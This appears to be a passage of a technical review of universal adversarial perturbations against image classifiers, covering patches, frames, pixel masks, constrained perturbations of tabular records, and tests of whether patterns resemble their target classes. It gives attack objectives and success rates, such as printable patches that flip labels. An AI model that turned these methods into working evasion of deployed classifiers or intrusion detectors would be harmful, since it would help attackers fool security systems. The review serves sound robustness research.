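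$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le 10}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(L(v),\,L(x+v)\big)\big].$$

Each search ends up with a target class, although nobody picks one. When the pattern was added to photographs that the search had not used, VGG-19 labelled 93% of them "common iguana", ResNet-152 labelled 84% "theater curtain", VGG-16 labelled 84% "sock" and DenseNet-121 labelled 78% "carton". Each network also gave the same label, with at least 94% confidence, to the pattern alone, where people see only a regular texture.

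Under the same cap, VGG-19 assigned its most common label to just 16% of images when the perturbation came from the 2017 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The new objective therefore changed the errors a great deal, but it did not produce a recognisable iguana.

Ye and colleagues' results only partly support their description of dominant patterns as a property of the network and independent of the data. When they searched with photographs from COCO, another large collection, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 kept their dominant classes, but VGG-16 switched from "sock" to "church" and DenseNet-121 from "carton" to "theater curtain".

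They also froze VGG-19's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the final layers to classify CIFAR-10. The old iguana pattern made the new classifier label 99.99% of images "frog". This is suggestive because iguanas and frogs are somewhat alike, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a single case could easily be a coincidence.

### A visible patch of unlimited strength

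Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, limited the area of the change and let the pixels inside it take any value. The result is an adversarial patch, a sticker that an attacker can print and place in a scene. Let $A(p,x,l,r)$ be image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a rotation and rescaling $r$. The search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,l,r}\big[\log \Pr(t\mid A(p,x,l,r))\big],$$

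where $t$ is the target class. Averaging over locations, angles and sizes forces the patch to work wherever someone puts it. In one demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it reported "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues also pasted in a picture of a real toaster as a control, and it did much worse than the patches. They attribute the difference to salience. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several things, so a network has to learn which item is the most prominent, and a patch can be more prominent than any real object. If they are right, a system that labels each object separately should report a toaster and still find the banana, which they expected but did not test. The control does not show whether the patch exaggerates real toaster features or exploits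 something unrelated to toasters.

Their disguised patches are perhaps the most direct evidence that the constraint determines the appearance. In one version, they penalised the patch for differing from a tie-dye design and gave it the shape of a peace sign. It kept much of its ability to produce the target label, but a person looking at it would mostly see the design they had chosen and learn very little about the target class.

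Patches can also be made without gradients. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. This suits constraints on which pixels may change, because a pixel is either in the pattern or not, and gradient steps work poorly for such choices. To make universal patches, they scored each proposal on 30 images with the patch at random positions, and drew new images and positions every 10,000 queries. Patches of 50 by 50 pixels, 5% of the picture, made VGG-16 predict the target class on about 71% to 73% of images, averaged over ten target classes.

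A border can work better than a patch. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, left the photograph whole and added a frame four pixels wide around it, which took up less than 7% of the enlarged picture. ResNet-50 then predicted the target class on 99.7% of images, averaged over eight targets. A frame of random noise with the same width only lowered the network's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Żołna and colleagues say that Brown and colleagues' patch has to cover at least 10% of the picture to succeed 90% of the time. However, the patch had to work anywhere in the picture, whereas a frame is always in the same place.

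### Selecting pixels from an untouched image

Zhao and colleagues designed their search to show what a network has learned about a class. They start with a picture called the canvas and search for which of its pixels to paste onto images of other classes. The pasted pixels keep their original values and positions.

In the mixing formula, the canvas is $p$, and the mask starts at 0.5 for every pixel. At each step, the computer mixes the canvas with four images from other classes and adjusts the mask to lower

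$$-\log f_t(\tilde x)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n m_i.$$

Here $f_t$ is the network's probability for the target class and $n$ is the number of pixels. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with each pixel that the mask takes from the canvas. With $\alpha$ around 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 for using the whole canvas and 0.01 for using 5% of it. Raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the first term by 0.18, so a modest gain in probability can outweigh the penalty for a much larger mask.

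The penalty alone therefore doesn't fix the size of the pattern. After five passes through the images, Zhao and colleagues set mask values above a threshold $\gamma$ to 1 and values below it to 0. They choose $\gamma$ so that a chosen share of pixels remains, usually 5%.

Thresholding also changes the network's input. Suppose a canvas pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the pixel beneath it 0.2. With a mask value of 0.5, the network receives a blend of 0.55 during the search, but the final pattern contains either 0.9 or nothing at that pixel. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) presents a method for explaining the prediction on a single image. The method avoids much of this mismatch by fixing the mask's area from the start and allowing only smooth masks.

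#### The choice of canvas

Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of canvas:

- A positive canvas is a photograph of the target class that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.
- A negative canvas shows some other class, but the network confidently mistakes it for the target.
- A random canvas can be any image in the dataset.
- A white canvas is blank, so the pattern has a shape but no colour or texture of its own.

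They recommend searching on five canvases and keeping the pattern with the lowest loss. The choice of canvas can make a large difference. Five positive canvases for "hook" on ImageNet gave scores from 0.51 to 1.27, and five for "frog" on CIFAR-10 gave scores from 0.14 to 0.38.

The score is what Zhao and colleagues call predictive power, a ratio of two accuracies:

$$\text{predictive power}=\frac{\text{share of other-class images labelled } t \text{ with the pattern}}{\text{share of genuine class-}t\text{ images labelled } t}.$$

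The score is the pattern's targeted success rate divided by the share of genuine images of the class that the network recognises. For "airplane" on CIFAR-10, these rates were 71% and 95.3%, giving a score of 0.745. The score can exceed 1 if the network is bad at recognising the class. On ImageNet, the network recognised only 26% of genuine photographs of a chain but labelled 62% of other images "chain" when they carried the pattern, giving a score of 2.385.

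#### Results on normally trained networks

Zhao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 ImageNet classes. With positive canvases, the average predictive power at each pattern size was:

| Share of pixels pasted | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

They summarise the 5% results as about 60% of the predictive information that the network has learned. That reads too much into the ratio, which compares how often two things produce a label and does not measure how much of the network's knowledge about the class the pattern contains. For example, a score of 2.385 for "chain" can't mean that the pattern contains more than twice what the network knows about chains.

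The patterns are easier to interpret than faint noise. Zhao and colleagues describe shapes related to the class, and some patterns, such as those for "acorn" and "ant", contain several objects. They also found that the CIFAR-10 patterns changed during training, from horizontal and vertical lines after three passes through the data to simple object shapes after ten and finer shapes later.

Some of this readability comes from the canvas. Pixels cut from a photograph of an acorn are likely to look like bits of acorn, whatever the network has learned. White canvases are better evidence because they contain no object, and Zhao and colleagues report visible shapes on them too. All four kinds of canvas gave similar patterns on CIFAR-10 but different ones on ImageNet, although their average scores there were similar.

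A natural piece of the object is usually not enough to make the network predict the object's class. Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a class score, to cut the most important 10% out of each positive canvas. When pasted onto other images, these regions had considerably lower predictive power than the optimised patterns. Brown and colleagues' optimised pattern likewise worked better than a real toaster.

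### Comparing pasted pixels with full-image noise

Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with targeted universal perturbations, using caps of 8, 16 and 32 on the change to each pixel:

| | Pasted pixels, 5% of image | Full image, cap 8 | Full image, cap 16 | Full image, cap 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.944 |

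The first column is not directly comparable with the others, because it gives predictive power, which is divided by the network's accuracy on genuine images, while the others give undivided targeted success rates. With that caveat, the pasted pixels appear to beat the weakest full-image perturbation on ImageNet and come close to the middle one.

The correction is large on ImageNet. In the detailed results for 50 classes, predictive power averages 0.70, but multiplying each class's score by its accuracy gives an average success rate of about 50%. The same conversion would reduce 0.623 to roughly 45%, well below the 61% of the weakest full-image perturbation. On CIFAR-10, where the network recognises 94% of genuine images, it reduces 0.609 to about 57%.

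There is also no neutral way to match the strength of the two constraints, because whether the pasted pattern counts as stronger or weaker depends on the norm. Suppose each pasted pixel differs from the one it replaces by 80 brightness steps. The largest change is then 80, ten times the lowest cap, but the average change over the whole picture is only 4, half the lowest cap. By Euclidean length, the pattern is equivalent to a change of about 18 at every pixel, slightly more than the middle cap.

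The choice of test images may also matter. Zhao and colleagues computed the CIFAR-10 perturbations on the entire test set, which left no unseen test images to score them on. They searched for their own patterns on a fifth of the test images.

Croce and colleagues' patches also cover 5% of the picture. They succeeded on over 70% of images, against about 50% for the pasted pixels, even though they were placed at random positions. Choosing colours freely may therefore help an attacker more than choosing positions freely, but the patches were tested on VGG-16 and the pasted pixels on ResNet-50, so part of the gap could come from the networks.

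### Optimising the canvas too

If choosing the pixels and choosing their colours both help, doing both should help more. Zhao and colleagues tried this by starting from a positive canvas and alternating five steps on the mask with five steps on the canvas.

On CIFAR-10, the patterns still contained parts of objects, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, the selected pixels moved mostly to the four corners and showed nothing recognisable. The scores did not improve much either:

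| Class | Fixed canvas | Optimised canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane (CIFAR-10) | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| Deer (CIFAR-10) | 0.698 | 0.659 |
| Frog (CIFAR-10) | 0.383 | 0.515 |
| Tabby (ImageNet) | 0.547 | 0.164 |
| Analog clock (ImageNet) | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| Bagel (ImageNet) | 1.000 | 0.816 |

Allowing the search to change the canvas cannot lower the best achievable score, because the search can also leave the canvas alone. The drop for "tabby" must therefore come from the procedure. Zhao and colleagues point out that thresholding discards 95% of the optimised canvas, including most of the changes that had been lowering the loss.

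They explain the corners by saying that the network has learned least about these regions and is most vulnerable there. A simpler possibility, which doesn't require the network to have learned less about the corners, is that something pasted there rarely covers the main object in the other image. On a fixed canvas, the search can use the edge of a bagel only where the photograph has one, but once the colours can change, any position can hold useful content. Żołna and colleagues' frames show that pixels around the edge of an image are enough for almost complete control of the label.

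### Learned and unlearned patterns

Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between their patterns and universal perturbations, which they place in "unlearned", low-probability pockets of the input space. They argue that their search has to find pixel locations that the network has learned well, because it does not perturb anything.

A mask gives more freedom than the argument accounts for. There are more than $10^{4000}$ ways to choose 5% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. On a white canvas, choosing pixels amounts to drawing in white, so the optimiser can draw whatever fools the network.

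Fong and Vedaldi had already encountered this problem in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), where they searched for the part of an image that a network's prediction depends on. Some of their masks missed the object and introduced sharp, unnatural marks that happened to disrupt the network. In one case, the mask put marks in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. To prevent this, they penalised abrupt changes in the mask, enlarged it from a low-resolution version and shifted the image slightly at random during the search, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes.

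Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on abrupt changes. A weak version lowered the average ImageNet score only from 0.623 to 0.597, but a version five times stronger lowered it to 0.272. They conclude that the penalty removes predictive background noise and that such noise plays an important role in these networks. That reading is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that the search reveals learned shapes, because much of the predictive power seems to depend on scattered pixels that a smooth shape would leave out.

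A network may have learned to classify images from scattered pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reduced each CIFAR-10 image to the 5% of its pixels that best preserved a network's prediction, and blacked out the rest. Four people could name the class of only 19% of these reduced images. New networks trained on reduced images classified reduced test images with 92% to 95% accuracy, about the same as ordinary networks on full images. When the pixels were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 50% to 54%.

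On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels in each image reached 71% accuracy. The pixels that were enough for a confident prediction often lay along the borders of the photographs, far from the main object. So a network may have learned a pattern even if the pattern looks meaningless or lies near the edge of the image.

A trained network selected the pixels after processing the whole picture, so their positions could reveal its prediction. Some of the new networks' accuracy may come from those positions.

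Researchers could test Zhao and colleagues' claim by making pasted patterns and full-image perturbations that have the same targeted success rate on one network. They could then train new networks on images carrying one kind or the other, labelled with the target class, and test them on real photographs. If the claim is right, only the networks trained with pasted patterns should learn anything about the class.

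Trying the patterns on retrained copies of the original network is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. When Carter and colleagues showed one network's reduced images to another copy trained in the same way, the copy classified only 26% of them correctly, although new networks could learn from such images. A pattern that fails on a second network may therefore still be related to the class. Zhao and colleagues found that their patterns did transfer from a normal network to ones with planted backdoor triggers, but they didn't run this test on the full-image perturbations.

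A made-up class would be a useful control. Researchers could give one label to a random set of training photographs with no object in common, then run the mask search for that label. If the search still found strong patterns with convincing shapes, those shapes would be poor evidence of what a network has learned about real classes.

### Rules for data other than images

A photograph with a few altered pixels is still a possible photograph. A loan application with a few altered numbers may be impossible, for example because the stated ratio of debt to income no longer matches the debt and the income. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, searched for universal perturbations of such records. They write the rules as inequalities, $g(x)\le b$, and count a success only if the perturbed record both fools the classifier and obeys every rule:

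$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i+v)\le b\ \text{ and the classifier mislabels } x_i+v\big].$$

The search looks for a short $v$ while penalizing broken rules and records that keep their correct label. It periodically raises the penalty on any rule that a record still breaks, so persistent violations gradually outweigh the other terms in the objective.

A universal perturbation $v$ can break rules that tie features together, such as the rule that a debt-to-income ratio equals debt divided by income. Suppose one applicant owes 10,000 on an income of 50,000, a ratio of 0.20, and another owes 30,000 on an income of 60,000, a ratio of 0.50. If $v$ adds 10,000 to each income, the ratios should fall to 0.17 and 0.43. But $v$ must change both ratios by the same amount, so at least one will no longer match the applicant's debt and income. An attack that computes a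 separate change for each record can avoid this problem.

This may be why loans were so hard to attack. Nishad and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.4, between 8% and 18% of the average record's length. Their success rates on 3,000 unseen records per dataset were:

| Data | Universal, with rules in the search | 2017 algorithm | Separate change for each record, with rules |
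|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 2.9% | 0% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic | 58.3% | 4.4% | 83.8% |
| Medical device traffic | 75.4% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 49.6% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution system | 12.2% | 0% | 25.6% |

The 2017 algorithm ignores the rules, so its perturbations may have fooled the classifiers on many records but broken the rules. The zeros therefore do not mean that the classifiers resisted the algorithm.

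Without a list of physical rules for the two water systems, Nishad and colleagues used a linear combination of sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, and allowed it to rise to one standard deviation above its average. This test is lenient, and an engineer who knows how the pumps and valves interact might reject many records that pass it. The universal attacks also started from normal records, so they produced false alarms in the network and water data, and hiding a real intrusion could be easier or harder.

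### How the constraints compare

The success rates in the table below come from different networks and classes, so small differences between rows mean little. The rates for pasted pixels were converted from predictive power.

| What may change | Source | Visibility | Targeted success | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 10 | Ye and colleagues | Very faint | 78–93%, for a class nobody chose | Regular texture, no recognisable object |
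| Every pixel, by up to 8, 16 or 32 | Zhao and colleagues | Faint at 8, obvious at 32 | 61%, 68% and 94% on ImageNet | Some object structure on CIFAR-10, abstract on ImageNet |
| A square patch, 5% of the image | Croce and colleagues | Obvious | 71–73% | Not tested |
| A patch that resembles a chosen design | Brown and colleagues | Obvious, but looks harmless | Somewhat below an undisguised patch | Shows the chosen design |
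| A frame four pixels wide | Żołna and colleagues | Obvious, but leaves the photograph whole | 99.7% | Too thin to show an object |
| Which 5% of a fixed canvas to paste | Zhao and colleagues | Obvious | About 45–50% on ImageNet | Shapes related to the class, partly from the canvas |
| Which 5% to paste, and its colours | Zhao and colleagues | Obvious | Usually no better than a fixed canvas | Parts of objects on CIFAR-10, nothing recognisable on ImageNet |
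| Numbers in a record, within rules | Nishad and colleagues | Passes the rule checks | 3–75% | A list of changed values, with no picture to inspect |

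## Inspecting a pattern for signs of its target class

Anyone with a finished pattern and access to the network can check the pattern for signs of the target class without further training. The quickest check is to compare logits. Scoring pieces of the pattern separately, or scoring shifted copies of it, takes a little longer. A pattern can do well on these checks because it resembles the target class or for unrelated reasons.

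### Comparing logits

Zhang and colleagues fed three inputs to a network separately: a photograph $a$, a pattern $b$ and their sum $c=a+b$. They then measured how closely the sum's list of logits follows each of the other two lists, using the Pearson correlation:

$$r(L_b,L_c)=\frac{\sum_i (L_{b,i}-\bar L_b)(L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (L_{b,i}-\bar L_b)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)^2}}.$$

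Here $\bar L$ is the average of a list. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

Take an invented network with five classes and a "sea lion" pattern on a picture of a dog:

| Input | Dog | Cat | Sea lion | Boat | Toaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pattern | 2 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
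| Sum | 4 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The pattern's logits differ from their average by −1, −3, 5, 0 and −1, and the sum's logits differ from theirs by −1, −4, 8, −1 and −2. The products of the paired differences add up to 55. Dividing by $\sqrt{36}\times\sqrt{86}\approx55.6$ gives a correlation of 0.99. Using the photograph's logits instead of the pattern's gives 0.22, so the network responds to the sum almost as it responds to the pattern alone.

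Zhang and colleagues first tried the measure on 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, using VGG-19. For 445 pairs, the network gave the combined picture the same label as one of the two originals, and that original had the higher correlation 96% of the time. For the other 555, the network gave the combined picture a label that matched neither original, and the two correlations were closer together. The measure is therefore most useful when one input clearly determines the network's label for the combined picture.

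With a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, Zhang and colleagues got these results on VGG-19:

| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation of sum with photograph | Correlation of sum with added input | Label of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | Lorikeet |
| A photograph of a macaque | 0.88 | 0.41 | Lorikeet |
| Universal pattern, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
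| Universal pattern, "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | Sea lion |
| Image-specific perturbation, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | Macaw |
| Image-specific perturbation, "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | Sea lion |

Universal patterns also dominated a photograph of a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and one of a water tower on AlexNet. Image-specific perturbations did not, although the targeted one on AlexNet came close, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.42 for the photograph.

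The untargeted image-specific perturbation changed the label from lorikeet to macaw, another parrot, but left most of the thousand logits in proportion, which shows that a label can change while the photograph still dominates. Zhang and colleagues think that image-specific perturbations form features only in combination with their photograph. The targeted result supports this, because the separate responses to the photograph and the perturbation explain only 45% of the variation in the logits of their sum, compared with about 91% for the universal "sea lion" pattern. Each percentage is the sum of the two squared correlations, which assumes that the logits of the photograph and the perturbation are uncorrelated.

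A high correlation mainly means that the pattern produces the stronger response. In a linear classifier, the sum's logits are the photograph's plus the pattern's, apart from a constant for each class. If the photograph's and pattern's logits are uncorrelated and the pattern's have three times the standard deviation, the sum's logits have a correlation of $3/\sqrt{10}\approx0.95$ with the pattern's and $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ with the photograph's. This can happen even if the pattern does not resemble a sea lion. But the lorikeet photograph's correlation of 0.06 is well below 0.32, so the real pattern seems to have suppressed the response to the photograph as well as outweighing it.

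A targeted search can also inflate the correlation by raising one logit far above the rest. For example, suppose two lists of 1,000 logits both have a value of 100 for "sea lion", while their other logits are unrelated and average zero with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is 0.53 because of that single class. Repeating the calculation without the target's logit would remove this effect. It probably doesn't explain the untargeted result of 0.84, because the top label there had a probability of only 6%.

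*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, extended the comparison to the network's inner layers. It used an untargeted pattern that made VGG-16 label 90% of images "brain coral". The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the photograph in the first few layers, but closer to its response to the pattern in most later layers. The classes with the highest logits for the pattern alone were also almost the same as those with the highest average logits for the perturbed images.

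### Photographs as noise

If photographs really act "like noise" to a universal pattern, as Zhang and colleagues concluded, the choice of photographs for the search should hardly matter. They tested this with eight target classes, replacing the ImageNet photographs with COCO, with Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of everyday objects, or with Places365, a collection of scenes. The average targeted success rates on ImageNet test images were:

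| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Pascal VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| VGG-19 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.3% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% |

Weng and colleagues found much the same. With the clamped loss, patterns from COCO did as well as those from ImageNet, but with cross-entropy they did two percentage points worse. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' averages for unrelated photographs were within about three points of those for the original data, and slightly higher on three of the four networks.

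Some failures don't show in the averages. For the target "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74% with ImageNet photographs but 24% with Places365. The Places365 pattern still fooled the network on 94% of images, but the resulting label was usually not "fig".

The source of the photographs also matters much more when there are few of them. On VGG-16, ten ImageNet photographs gave a success rate of 66%, while ten from Places365 gave 0.7%. With 100 photographs, the rates were 79% and 53%, and the gap disappeared at 1,000. Ten Places365 scenes may be too uniform to represent the variety of ImageNet.

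Zhang and colleagues computed "sea lion" patterns on blank white images and on Gaussian noise (random variation in each pixel) instead of photographs. Both patterns had targeted success rates below 1% on all five networks. The network labelled the pattern from white images "sea lion" when it was the only input, but the pattern lost its effect when added to a photograph. The pattern from Gaussian noise had stripes, and the network labelled it "zebra". Feeding in the pattern alone is therefore a useful first check, but it can't replace a test on real photographs.

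The search may not need natural photographs, at least for untargeted patterns. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used artificial jigsaw images, which are smooth locally but mix coarse and fine detail. The fooling ratio, averaged over five networks, was 84% with jigsaws, 68% with Gaussian noise, 62% with flat images and 94% with ImageNet photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* objects that noise and jigsaws lack meaningful content, and instead draws its training images from the unfinished pattern plus random noise. These ratios don't show whether jigsaws would work for a chosen class such as "sea lion".

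Another result in the 2021 paper fits less well with the idea that photographs are only noise. When Zhang and colleagues computed untargeted patterns on photographs from one class at a time, the dominant label was "candle" for quilts, "peacock" for accordions and "timber wolf" for Sussex spaniels. Repeated runs on the same class usually gave the same dominant label. The photographs must therefore influence which features the search puts into the pattern, even if the finished pattern works on most other photographs.

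Photographs also differ in how well they resist a finished pattern. When Zhang and colleagues added the "sea lion" pattern to a picture of a pineapple, VGG-19 still labelled it "pineapple" with over 99% confidence, and the sum's correlation was 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the pattern. In the 2021 tests, one untargeted pattern for VGG-16 failed on 1,282 of 50,000 images and another failed on 1,307. Both failed on 1,028 of the same images, compared with about 34 expected if failures were independent. The resistant images tended to have more fine detail, such as repeated edges. "Like noise" is still a fair description of how most photographs affect the logits once a strong pattern covers them.

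### Scoring patches separately

The logits describe the pattern as a whole, so Park and colleagues scored small pieces separately to find out which parts have an effect. They grouped 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as bird, dog and truck, and computed patterns for each on a ResNet-18. They cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each pattern, each covering about an eighth of a 224-by-224 image. Then they added one square at a time to the test images and recorded how often the network predicted the target class.

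The squares with the highest success rates also looked most like the target class, both for patterns with a limited Euclidean length and for patterns with a cap on each pixel. A recognisable pattern alone would be weaker evidence, because the network might have responded to something other than the part that people recognise. However, Park and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, knowing the target. In a stricter test, people who don't know the target would name the class of each square.

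Squares from a pattern with a limited Euclidean length can differ greatly in strength, because the search makes only small changes to unhelpful regions. A strong square might score well only because it makes bigger changes. To rule this out, Park and colleagues scaled every square up to the length of the strongest one. Squares from the capped patterns already had similar lengths, so they did not scale those.

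Rescaling changes what the test measures. Suppose one square has length 3 and succeeds on 40% of images, while another has length 1 and succeeds on 15%. If tripling the weaker square's changes raises its success rate to 40%, the two squares are equally effective at the same length, but the weaker one still contributed less to the original pattern. It therefore makes sense to report the scores both before and after rescaling.

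Squares that do little alone may still contribute to the full pattern's effect. Park and colleagues blanked out low-scoring squares in the capped patterns, or replaced them with copies of the best square, and either change lowered the full pattern's success rate. The effect therefore comes from the unrecognisable parts of the pattern as well as the few recognisable squares.

The location of the squares matters too. In Weng and colleagues' patterns for "goose", most of the fine detail related to the class was near the borders, which they suggest is because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle. Someone who inspected only the centre of such a pattern could easily miss its most goose-like parts.

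### Shifting the pattern

A photograph of a bird still shows a bird if the whole picture moves 20 pixels to the left. Park and colleagues tested whether patterns also still work when shifted. They computed image-specific "bird" perturbations for 256 test images, then moved each perturbation across its own image in steps of four pixels, wrapping it around at the edges. They did the same with ten universal patterns, using all 256 images for each.

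The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to 10%, which is chance with ten classes, when Park and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels. Universal patterns became less effective but stayed above chance after much larger shifts. The results were similar when the team didn't wrap pixels pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge.

This tolerance fits the idea that the pattern contains something like a bird, but their own explanation doesn't require a bird at all. Let $T$ shift a picture and $T^{-1}$ shift it back. A shifted photograph $T(x)$ is still a plausible photograph, so a universal pattern $v$ should work on it. If the network gives the same label wherever things are in the picture, it should treat $T(x)+v$ like

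$$T^{-1}\big(T(x)+v\big)=x+T^{-1}(v).$$

The shifted pattern $T^{-1}(v)$ should therefore work on the original photograph. This follows only from the pattern's universality and the network's tolerance of shifts, so it would also apply to a meaningless pattern. Real networks are not perfectly tolerant of shifts, and photographers tend to centre their subjects, which may be why shifting a universal pattern still weakens it.

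A repeating texture can pass the test even more easily. A checkerboard of two-pixel squares repeats every four pixels, so it would be unchanged at every position in Park and colleagues' grid. Smaller shifts or steps that don't match the repeat would reveal the problem.

Shifts also make it harder to tell whether different searches find different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought they do because their five GoogLeNet patterns had low cosine similarities. Park and colleagues doubt that cosine similarity is the right measure. Their repeated searches for "feline" produced similar-looking patterns, and a penalty meant to make them more diverse mostly rearranged the same motifs. Moving the two-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0 with the original, although the texture is the same.

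### Using more images in the search

A perturbation can be computed on one image (image-specific), on many (universal), or on any number in between. Park and colleagues computed "bird" patterns on increasing numbers of images and found that the patterns became more recognisable, with clear improvement only from about 64 images. This is probably because details suited to one photograph cancel out over many, while whatever helps on most of them accumulates. Using several crops and other altered versions of a single photograph also gave somewhat recognisable patterns, but they were less clear.

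Clearer patterns may be less informative in some ways. In the same study, new networks learned less about the real classes from patterns computed on more images.

The training labels also affect what the patterns look like. Park and colleagues trained another network to tell apart the 60 original classes, including six kinds of bird, and computed a pattern for each kind of bird. The results included the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. This is fairly good evidence that the patterns reflect distinctions the network has learned, since generic bird-like shapes would not distinguish the species.

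### Limits of visual inspection

A pattern limited to 10 brightness steps is too faint to inspect directly, so researchers increase its contrast. Park and colleagues cut off extreme values at three standard deviations and stretched the rest over the full range from black to white. This makes faint structure visible but gives weak and strong patterns similar contrast. A viewer who already knows the target is "sea lion" may see flippers in almost any set of dark curves.

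Selecting which patterns to show makes this worse. Park and colleagues say that, for the full ImageNet network, they displayed the classes with the clearest patterns. On CIFAR-10, some searches for "bird" and "cat" failed and produced nothing recognisable. A fair test would choose the classes before computing the patterns, mix in patterns for other classes, and ask people to match each pattern to its target.

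In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues show that the opposite mistake is also possible. They computed image-specific perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph. A single network's perturbation looked like noise, but the averages showed recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People choosing among 20 classes identified the object in 81% of the averages, compared with 5% by guessing. VGG-16 identified 56% of the averages and about 5% of the single perturbations.

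Averaging 270 independent sources of noise makes the noise about 16 times weaker, so a shape with a tenth of the noise's strength could become visible. Failing to see an object in a single perturbation therefore doesn't prove it is absent. But averages are also much stronger attacks than single perturbations of equal size. The averages lowered the mean accuracy of four test networks from 82% to 13%, while single perturbations lowered it to 63%. The clear shape in an average may be only a small part of what any one network's perturbation does.

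The shape may also belong to the wrong class. The people in this test identified the original object, because the untargeted perturbations mostly contained an inverted copy of it that reduced its contrast. Menn and colleagues found subtler signs of the target class when the two classes were closely related. For example, the perturbation that turned a hen into a cock showed a larger, redder crest. They expected such features to cancel in the average for distant pairs, such as a car and a snake, because different networks make that change in different ways.

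Even when the target is clearly recognisable, the network may be responding to its texture. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues fed networks a plain, unoptimised checkerboard. Most labelled it "window screen", and ImageNet's photographs of window screens contain a similar mesh. The label doesn't show that the networks recognise a screen as an object with a frame and a window behind it. A sea lion pattern could work the same way, through wet fur or ripples in water.

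Cutting the pattern into small tiles, shuffling them and scoring the result could help separate texture from shape. Shuffling breaks up outlines but preserves most of the fine texture, so a pattern that still works nearly as well probably depends on texture. A large drop in the score would be harder to interpret, since the new edges between tiles could disrupt the texture too.

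## Testing whether the network uses the same directions to classify

A pattern that looks meaningless to people may follow directions that the network uses to classify ordinary photographs. A picture with $d$ brightness values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and adding a pattern moves that point in one direction. Researchers have studied why the same direction takes many images across a decision boundary, and whether a network can still classify images reduced to their components along such directions.

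### Flat and curved boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) first assume that the boundary near each image is flat. Let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$, and suppose that for most images $r(x)$ lies close to the same $m$-dimensional subspace. Some direction in that subspace will then change most labels, although some images have to move forward along it and others backward. The required length grows with $\sqrt m$, while random noise needs a length that grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, $m$ is at most 999, so $\sqrt m$ is at most about 32. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388.

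But in deep networks, the shortest perturbations typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes. In that case, the flat model allows universal perturbations to be much longer than the ones researchers find, so it can't fully explain them.

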